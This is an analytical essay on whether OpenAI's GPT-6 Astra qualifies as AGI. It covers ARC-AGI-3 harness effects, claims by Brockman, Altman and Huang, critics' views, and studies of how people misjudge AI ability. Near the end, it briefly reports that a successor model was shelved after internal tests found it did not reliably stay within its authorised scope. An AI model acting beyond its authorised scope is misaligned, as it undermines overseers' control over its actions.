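Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of a briefing in which he had been more careful. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

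Axios reported that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relayed a blunter version from the Washington Post, in which he told reporters that Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch page, published the same day, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but mentions AGI only in the names of tests.

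Sam Altman's statements were even more ambiguous. Information Age reported that on a podcast shortly before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, but said he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios (2026).

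Brockman seems to have used a different standard. In an earlier podcast interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he predicted that AGI would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Computer use was Astra's main selling point, so his verdict was at least consistent with his prediction. But in OpenAI's own tables, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several steps and programs. Astra beat every rival listed on both tests, but its scores are far below what doing "almost any" task would require.

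### Two scores on the same test

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model was the same, but the harnesses let it keep different amounts of its earlier work.

A game takes many moves, so the harness sends the model a series of requests, and for each one the model reasons about the state of the game and decides what to do. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can write notes for itself and carry them into the next request, but it loses the reasoning behind them, roughly as if a human player forgot everything between turns except what was in a notebook. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, a feature called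 compaction condenses it so that the model can still build on what it has worked out.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
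| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous numbers come from different reasoning settings. Results under the two harnesses differ by 36 percentage points at "max" and 45 at "high". With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered, and every run cost less than its Standard equivalent. This suggests that Astra did worse under the Standard conditions mainly because it had to work things out again, not because it was unable to work them out.

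ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so badly on the games when it had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and solved an old problem in mathematics. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote that post, said in a Hacker News thread about OpenAI's launch that OpenAI's harness uses the default settings of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and that the company had not tuned it to the test.

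Chollet largely accepts this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to all of a company's outside developers. The 99.9% score is legitimate under that rule and is probably the better guide to the product customers buy. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

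The most widely shared comparison was misleading because it used a different harness for each model. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9%, scored with OpenAI's harness, beside 7.8% for its predecessor, Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without a warning. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's harness, it rose from roughly 30%, by Sanders' estimate, to 99%. Astra did far better than Sol with either harness, but the launch table made the improvement look larger than it was.

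A harness can also make the wrong model look like the breakthrough. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness built by Nvidia. Its earlier score was 30.2%. If clearing ARC-AGI-3 with a suitable harness were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would have a claim too. Nvidia's harness may not satisfy Chollet's rule, but people who call Astra AGI because it scored 99.9% need to explain why that rule should decide which model counts as AGI.

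### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize was impressed. It had tested about 500 members of the public on the games and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among people who finished it. With the Provider Adapter at the "max" setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines learned to finish the games. Chollet had predicted that a leading model would saturate the test in about a year, but it took six months.

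The result matters because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned these games efficiently, but they have fixed rules and definite goals, so doing well at them is little evidence of skills such as running a project whose aims keep changing. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning for Astra, adding "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

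Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was still lacking. According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), he sees invention as the main remaining gap, and the next version of the test will focus on it. Knoop and Altman therefore both treat invention as important to AGI, but Altman expected Astra to invent and Knoop had not yet seen it do so.

### Broader tests

Astra did less well on other benchmarks. OpenAI's own tables show that it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the same tables, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1.

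Artificial Analysis, the independent firm that produces the index, found improvements, including a drop in the hallucination rate on its knowledge test from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. But Astra was worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra also did worse on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. That decline should matter more than the games to anyone who accepts the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is about economically valuable work.

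The Next Web reports that, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private tests, which it says are meant to prevent gaming. Astra's score of 61 therefore can't be compared directly with scores on the new version.

### Verdicts before most people had access

According to ZURB, OpenAI gave Astra first to business customers in cybersecurity, then to influencers, while many Plus and Pro subscribers saw a waiting screen. Influencers with large audiences could therefore judge Astra from using it before ordinary customers could. Altman apologised within hours for the "messy rollout".

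People judged Astra without access to it. Three commenters in the Hacker News thread relied on material OpenAI had published or on experience with a different model. About an hour into the thread, one was ready to call Astra AGI because they could think of essentially nothing they did better than Fable, and inferred that a much stronger model must qualify. The same person called OpenAI's comparison with Sol extremely misleading. Another dismissed the launch as "farcical" after watching OpenAI's video, which seemed to cut away just before Astra did anything. A third noticed a misaligned sink and stovetop in a 3D house Astra had built.

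Some commenters judged the tests by their opinion of the model. One learned that Astra had scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and concluded that the index must be faulty, because there was "no way" Astra could be worse than Opus 5. The same person said they would trust only what users were saying two or three weeks after a launch, which is sensible, but they had judged Astra without waiting. The commenters chose to take part and wrote very early, so the thread can't be used to estimate how common each view was.

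OpenAI's launch page quotes several people who had used Astra. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said it immediately improved software testing, with clearer reports and easier-to-follow videos. Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey said it distinguished documents from established records and pointed out unsupported assumptions. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said Astra's code needed less reworking. They described particular jobs and compared Astra with earlier models, and none of those quoted called it AGI. They also mentioned no failures, but OpenAI chose the quotations. Ben Goertzel, an early user whom OpenAI did not quote, was less impressed.

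### Jensen Huang's endorsement

On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had left out Brockman's hedge and was describing a product he did not build.

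But Huang's company sold the hardware, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* noted that his post also promoted it by calling for 400,000 chips to come online. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did. That doesn't make him wrong, but it matters more than usual because he gave no definition or evidence. Readers had only his word, whereas they could check ARC Prize's table whatever they thought of ARC Prize.

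Astra has not been shown to meet Huang's earlier standard for AGI. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant an AI that could create a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, who analyses technology companies at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra's ability to do this would remain hypothetical until somebody saw such a business. TechSpot reports that Huang had recently called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call.

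When markets reopened on Tuesday, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Neither movement is strong evidence about AGI, since investors were also reacting to OpenAI's position against its rivals. The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which should rise sharply if people expect AI to speed up growth. Astra barely changed them, which suggests that investors did not expect explosive economic growth, but a system could meet several definitions of AGI without causing it.

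Halperin himself said that AGI had not arrived. He described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience is evidence about the previous model rather than GPT-6 Astra.

### The case for calling Astra AGI

The research firm Forrester made a more careful case in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which argues that Astra meets the definition of AGI Forrester had published 13 months earlier, in August 2025. Forrester had defined AGI as software that can act autonomously towards goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, beginning with "competent" AGI some time between 2026 and 2030. Forrester gives Astra full credit for building tools, but says that what Astra learns lasts only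 one session and that collaboration is its weakest area.

Publishing the criteria first was a strength, because Forrester could not adjust them to suit Astra. However, the criteria for the first stage are undemanding. They require effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, which fits poorly with a definition that mentions autonomy and action across domains. They also require a system to carry out related tasks over several days, but Forrester doesn't say whether Astra can.

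The evidence for tool-building is also weaker than it looks. Forrester presents the 62.7% score alongside the Python programs that Astra wrote during the games, as if both came from the same runs. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote those programs in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. ARC Prize warned that results from that harness reflect the model and its tools combined, and that its human testers had no such help. Forrester also has a commercial reason to say that AGI has arrived, since it sells advice and its article ends by inviting clients to book a session about what to do next.

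A stronger case would start with how Astra played the games. It worked out unfamiliar rules without instructions and needed less experience than most of the people who finished, using settings that OpenAI had not designed for the test. This is close to intelligence as Chollet defines it. Astra also operates ordinary software and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for over a decade until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 shortly before Astra's result. No independent person had yet reviewed what the new proof formally stated, according to a note in its files that a commenter quoted on Hacker News.

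Defenders can also argue that the harness should count. Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, points out that people rely on notebooks, calculators and other people, so it is not obvious why an AI must do without its tools. Even so, the day after the launch he called GPT-6 Astra "Proto-AGI", because he thought the public evidence did not yet show open-ended invention, superiority to humans at most economically valuable work, or reliable ability across the whole of ordinary life.

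Bauschard was more sympathetic to Brockman's talk of an "era". The first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones, and Astra might similarly begin the AGI era. But the first smartphone was already a smartphone. If Astra is only the forerunner of AGI, the claim is largely a forecast about later systems, and nobody can check it by testing Astra.

### The sceptics' reasons

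Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. His prediction about eight-year-olds is useful because people can check it, but he did not present it as a result of trying the model.

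Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition or measure is stable enough to support that judgement. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. But the lack of a stable definition would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI, so her argument supports withholding a verdict rather than giving a negative one.

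Marcus relies on a list of ten achievements he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The list includes writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. Forrester replies that several of the ten look more like superintelligence, and it is clearly right about the screenplay, which very few educated adults could write. Knowing when to laugh is a much fairer requirement. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game requirement, although commercial games are far more complicated.

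### Facts, definitions and trust

Walsh's prediction is factual, and somebody could test it in an afternoon by giving Astra and a few children the same tasks. But even if the children could do a task that Astra couldn't, Forrester would not have to withdraw its claim, because its first stage allows for serious weaknesses. That part of their disagreement is about the definition. ARC Prize and OpenAI likewise accept the same scores but disagree about what a model should have to do without help.

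Trust became an issue partly because OpenAI's published figures kept changing. The Next Web reports that Fortune's Emily Forlini compared saved copies of the launch page and found that five figures had changed. One of them, Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes were more innocent, since scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they have changed.

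At least one of the suspicious changes has a simple explanation. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. These are ARC Prize's scores for the "max" and "high" settings, respectively. OpenAI says on the page that it reports the best score at any setting, so it probably replaced one genuine result with a better one. This is a mild form of what Reuel and Hardy complained about, but it made almost no difference to the score.

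In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. Live Science mentioned the decision in its article on the AGI claim, but the researchers it quotes base their doubts about Astra on the benchmarks and how OpenAI reported them. The decision gives little reason to change a verdict on the original Astra, because it concerns another model and most definitions of AGI don't require a system to obey its instructions. But it could reasonably make people more cautious about OpenAI's assurances that its models are safe to leave unsupervised, which matters to anyone whose definition requires a system to work reliably on its own.

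## Experiments on how people judge an AI's range from a few tasks

Someone who called GPT-6 Astra AGI after a day of using it had probably tried it on a few dozen tasks at most. The claim covers a far wider range, including tasks this user will never try, so the user has to infer that a system that did well on some tasks would also do well on the rest. Researchers have studied this inference in several experiments. Most used models that companies have since replaced, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their findings about people may still hold.

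### Why the inference works for people

We make the same inference about each other, and it usually works. If a job candidate solves a hard problem in statistics, the interviewer doesn't check whether she can work out a percentage. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few results are good evidence about the rest.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, set out this reasoning as an "Ability Model". The model assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a field, that each task has a difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard.

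Suppose that a strong pupil gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 10%. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be either would put the chance of success on a hard question at 35%. Then the pupil fails an easy question, which a weak pupil is ten times as likely to do. The chance that the pupil is strong drops from 50% to 9%, and the expected success rate on hard questions drops to about 15%. (The numbers are invented.)

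This is sensible with pupils but can lead to serious errors with AI. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam at Wharton but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A teacher who saw a pupil miscount the letters would conclude that the pupil had no chance of passing the exam.

*CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 downloadable language models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use with people. Larger models tended to score higher across the tasks, so one good score is some evidence of others. But the larger models were not consistently closer to humans, so even a user who knows that a model is strong overall can't predict where it will fail from where a person would.

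*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) goes further, arguing that there is no theoretical basis for expecting ability on a benchmark to carry over to different inputs. It reports that models' answers no longer consistently matched people's once moral scenarios were reworded. Without such a theory, users can still rely on a pattern they have seen hold, but nobody can tell them in advance when it will fail. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), similarities between a model's answers and people's can lead even researchers to expect the model to generalise to related tasks as people do.

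### Twenty tasks without a failure

A simple invented example shows how far wrong the inference can go. A model succeeds on 99% of familiar tasks, meaning those similar to what it met in training, and on 30% of unfamiliar ones. A new user tries 20 tasks, all of them familiar. This is easy to do by accident, because the tasks that come to mind first, such as drafting a polite email or explaining relativity, are also the ones people write about most online. The chance that the user sees no failure at all is

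0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

The user then gives the model a job in which 20% of the steps are unfamiliar. The average success rate per step is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.852, or about 85%.

If the job has ten steps, each of which has to succeed, and the steps are independent, the model completes the job with a probability of

0.852¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

A user who assumed a 99% success rate for every step would have expected about 90%.

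Trying more familiar tasks would not help, because even 1,000 of them would give the user a very accurate estimate of the AI's success rate on familiar tasks, not on the real job. If the user had instead picked 20 steps at random from the real job, about three would have failed, and the chance of seeing no failures would have been only 4%.

The assumption that steps are independent is too pessimistic for a worker who can recover from mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper about the abilities that current tests of AI miss, points out that people often become less likely to fail as they continue with a task, because they learn or have an insight. If the model in the example noticed and repaired half of its failures, it would complete the job about 46% of the time. But the paper argues that current models are poor at this kind of recovery. It describes a model that kept proposing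 invalid chess positions, even though the model could have checked them with software it had already loaded.

A different user might underrate the same system. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model to a bridge whose supports are the things it knows. Half of the gaps between supports are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, and the planks sag over the long ones. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of a walk across the bridge is over long gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In Gans's theory, users whose tasks fall anywhere along the bridge meet more of a model's weaknesses than the simple average of the gaps would suggest.

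The user who tried only familiar tasks was like a walker who stayed over the short gaps. An enthusiast and a disappointed customer can both report truthfully on the same model if they use it for different tasks. In Gans's example, doubling the number of supports shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. A better model would therefore fail less badly but remain just as uneven. Gans chose his assumptions partly to make the mathematics manageable, so his example explains how surprising failures could persist as models improve, but it isn't evidence that they do.

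### What people expect after seeing one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They recruited participants through Prolific and asked each about 15 pairs of questions. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

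For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. They apparently did not see an AI's good answer about a television comedy as evidence of its ability at arithmetic. This is more cautious than declaring AGI after a few good answers, though participants saw only one answer at a time.

To collect enough cases where people changed their minds, Vafa and colleagues used software to select pairs of questions likely to produce them, then trained a statistical model on the responses. The model predicted a change of belief in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary use because of this selection, but the difference between them suggests that people learn more readily from failures. For instance, people barely change their expectations about advanced chemistry when an AI system gets a basic question about colours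 right, but are more likely to change them when it gets the question wrong.

The researchers also compared these expectations with how eight real models answered. Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football puzzle but failed an almost identical one. It also worked out an economic quantity but got a basic sum wrong. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident about the question that Llama 2 got wrong.

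A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users give the first model arithmetic problems and get correct answers. When they see the second solve multivariable problems, they assume it can solve single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers to those.

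The evidence that this happened with real models is fairly weak. Models were scored on a scale where 1 means that people's expectations matched the model's performance perfectly. When stakes were low, and users would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When stakes were high, and users needed to be 99% sure, it came last, at 0.379. But the best model at high stakes, a small one called Alpaca, scored only 0.392, and GPT-4's disadvantage there was much smaller than its advantage at low stakes. The researchers also estimated people's expectations with their statistical model instead of asking new participants about each system.

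### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply the Ability Model to AI. They gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for school pupils, and had adults on Prolific answer the same questions. The adults got 67% right, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82%. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong however hard people found them, so a question's difficulty for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

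People expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that humans find harder. The researchers asked 911 participants to predict its performance on ten questions each and paid them a little for accuracy. On average, participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones. But they didn't treat ChatGPT entirely like a person. When another 222 participants predicted how a random person would do, human difficulty affected their predictions about twice as much.

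In a further test, about 800 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a question that was hard for humans, saw it succeed or fail at a different one, and predicted again. By the study's estimates, a success on a hard question raised their expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty may have mattered less for failures because the question people had to predict was always hard, so a mistake on an easy one seemed less relevant.

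People who underrate an AI system after a silly mistake may also be less willing to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were useless, but some mistakes were understandable and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is understandable, while advice on baby food is bizarre. The participants' belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% further after bizarre mistakes than after understandable ones. Only 39% of those who saw bizarre mistakes then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

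Most of Dewey's answers to other questions were very useful, so the parents who were put off had underrated it. Fewer of them used Dewey after the experiment (1.3% compared with 3.3%), but this is a difference between roughly 6 people and 15.

Judging an AI by what humans find difficult can be reasonable. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found this similarity when people and models reasoned about content moderation dilemmas. Human difficulty is also a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing else about a system, but it becomes a mistake if users keep the guess when the evidence is against it.

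In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard questions.

When the AI had a name and typed its answers out like a commercial chatbot, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% gave the AI every question. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it every question. Human touches in a product may therefore encourage users to assume that its abilities are related in the same way as a person's. However, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, giving them all to the AI would produce 66% correct answers, compared with 72% for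 the best policy, and people may not have noticed such a small difference.

### Failures that users do not notice

In the cases so far, it has been clear whether each answer was right. But an early adopter who asks for a summary of a legal case often has to guess whether it is right, and may count a confident error as a success. If the 20 tasks in the earlier example were this hard to check, some of the apparent successes could be failures.

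Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people can tell whether a model's answer is correct. They showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

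The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model's own calculations assign to its answer, which chatbot users normally can't see. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence but only 59% or 60% for participants who read the standard explanations, so little of the models' useful information about their own reliability reached those participants.

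Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When participants changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's original answer was right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. A lawyer who tries a model on contracts would presumably do better, but many early adopters judge a system's range partly by its answers in fields they don't know.

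On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This overestimate may be larger than it would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the selected questions right. A participant whose estimates reflected experience with ordinary questions would have seemed overconfident.

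People did pay attention when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues calculated that matching such phrases to a model's internal confidence would help users tell right answers from wrong ones. This would work only if products expressed doubt at the right moments, which newer models still do imperfectly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and that they were more overconfident on harder questions.

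*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, and found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer usually gave more accurate estimates of their own reliability, but newer models did not always do so. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in a study that included models from the previous generation. A user who moves to the cheap version of a new model may therefore get less reliable warnings than before. Neither of these newer studies measured whether users had become better at spotting errors.

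### Developers who felt faster

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public answering questions that researchers had chosen. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead studied experienced programmers doing their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developers could use AI. When they used it, they mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

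Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

This experiment tested whether people could assess how useful AI was to them, not whether they thought it was AGI. Saving time doesn't require very broad abilities, as a calculator shows, and a slow assistant can still have them. But the result is a reason for caution about verdicts based on how much more an adopter seems to get done. These developers kept most of their initial optimism even though they knew their projects well and had finished the tasks.

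Many people also cited the result to argue that AI slows programmers down. It was reasonable evidence about early 2025 but is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
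| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. But METR thinks it probably did, and that the estimates of time saved are too low, because the most enthusiastic users avoided the experiment. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

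The lower pay may also have discouraged people, since METR offered $50 an hour instead of $150. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR called the data an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools and started to redesign the study.

Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, used the amount of code written at Anthropic to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output there. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. So by 2026, developers who said AI made them faster may well have been right. But the first study is still good evidence that developers can be wrong about this without noticing, and METR still regards developers' own estimates as potentially quite unreliable.

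### Whether more experience corrects the first impression

None of these experiments followed people's judgements of a new model's range over weeks of ordinary use, so they don't show whether early adopters who misjudge a system on the first day correct the mistake later. The closest recent work is a laboratory study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 American adults used one simulated assistant for three kinds of task, in random order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten of each and saw the correct answer every time.

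People's opinion of the assistant after one task affected what they expected of it on the next. If their estimate of its accuracy at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little strict, because it was supposedly the same assistant and participants didn't know that its abilities were independent. But this carryover means that someone who happens to start with a system's best skill will expect more of its other skills.

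Participants then corrected their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate by 20 points, they would typically lower it by about 10, even though they could see every mistake. An adopter who has to discover mistakes alone would presumably correct a first impression more slowly.

Gans's theory also implies that users learn slowly when a system has many kinds of use and its reliability varies sharply between them, because experience with one use then helps little with others. His model leaves out that real users can read about other people's failures. A complaint that spreads online may save thousands of users from discovering the same weakness themselves.

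A user who knew exactly where a system succeeds and fails would still need a rule for deciding whether those results amount to AGI. The researchers asked participants whether the next answer would be right, which worker was better, or how much time was saved, and people can change their minds about all of these without changing their minds about whether the system is AGI. Someone who lowers their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem from 80% to 70% may have thought it was AGI all along, or may never have considered the question.

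## Evidence that standards for AGI move

People can change their verdict on a system without learning anything new about it, by raising or lowering the standard it has to meet. People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, and sceptics accuse companies of lowering it until a product passes. Both sides call this moving the goalposts, and the accusation is sometimes fair, but people also change a standard because they have learned it was a bad one.

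### The AI effect

The mathematician Claude Shannon foresaw the AI effect in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that if a machine played chess well, people would have to either admit that thinking could be mechanised or "further restrict our concept" of thinking.

The best-known statement of the idea that these standards move is an adage from about 1970 by the computer scientist Larry Tesler. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler wrote in his CV that he had actually said "intelligence" is whatever machines haven't done yet. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

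The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the adage famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Pamela McCorduck complained in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that when researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it "just a computation".

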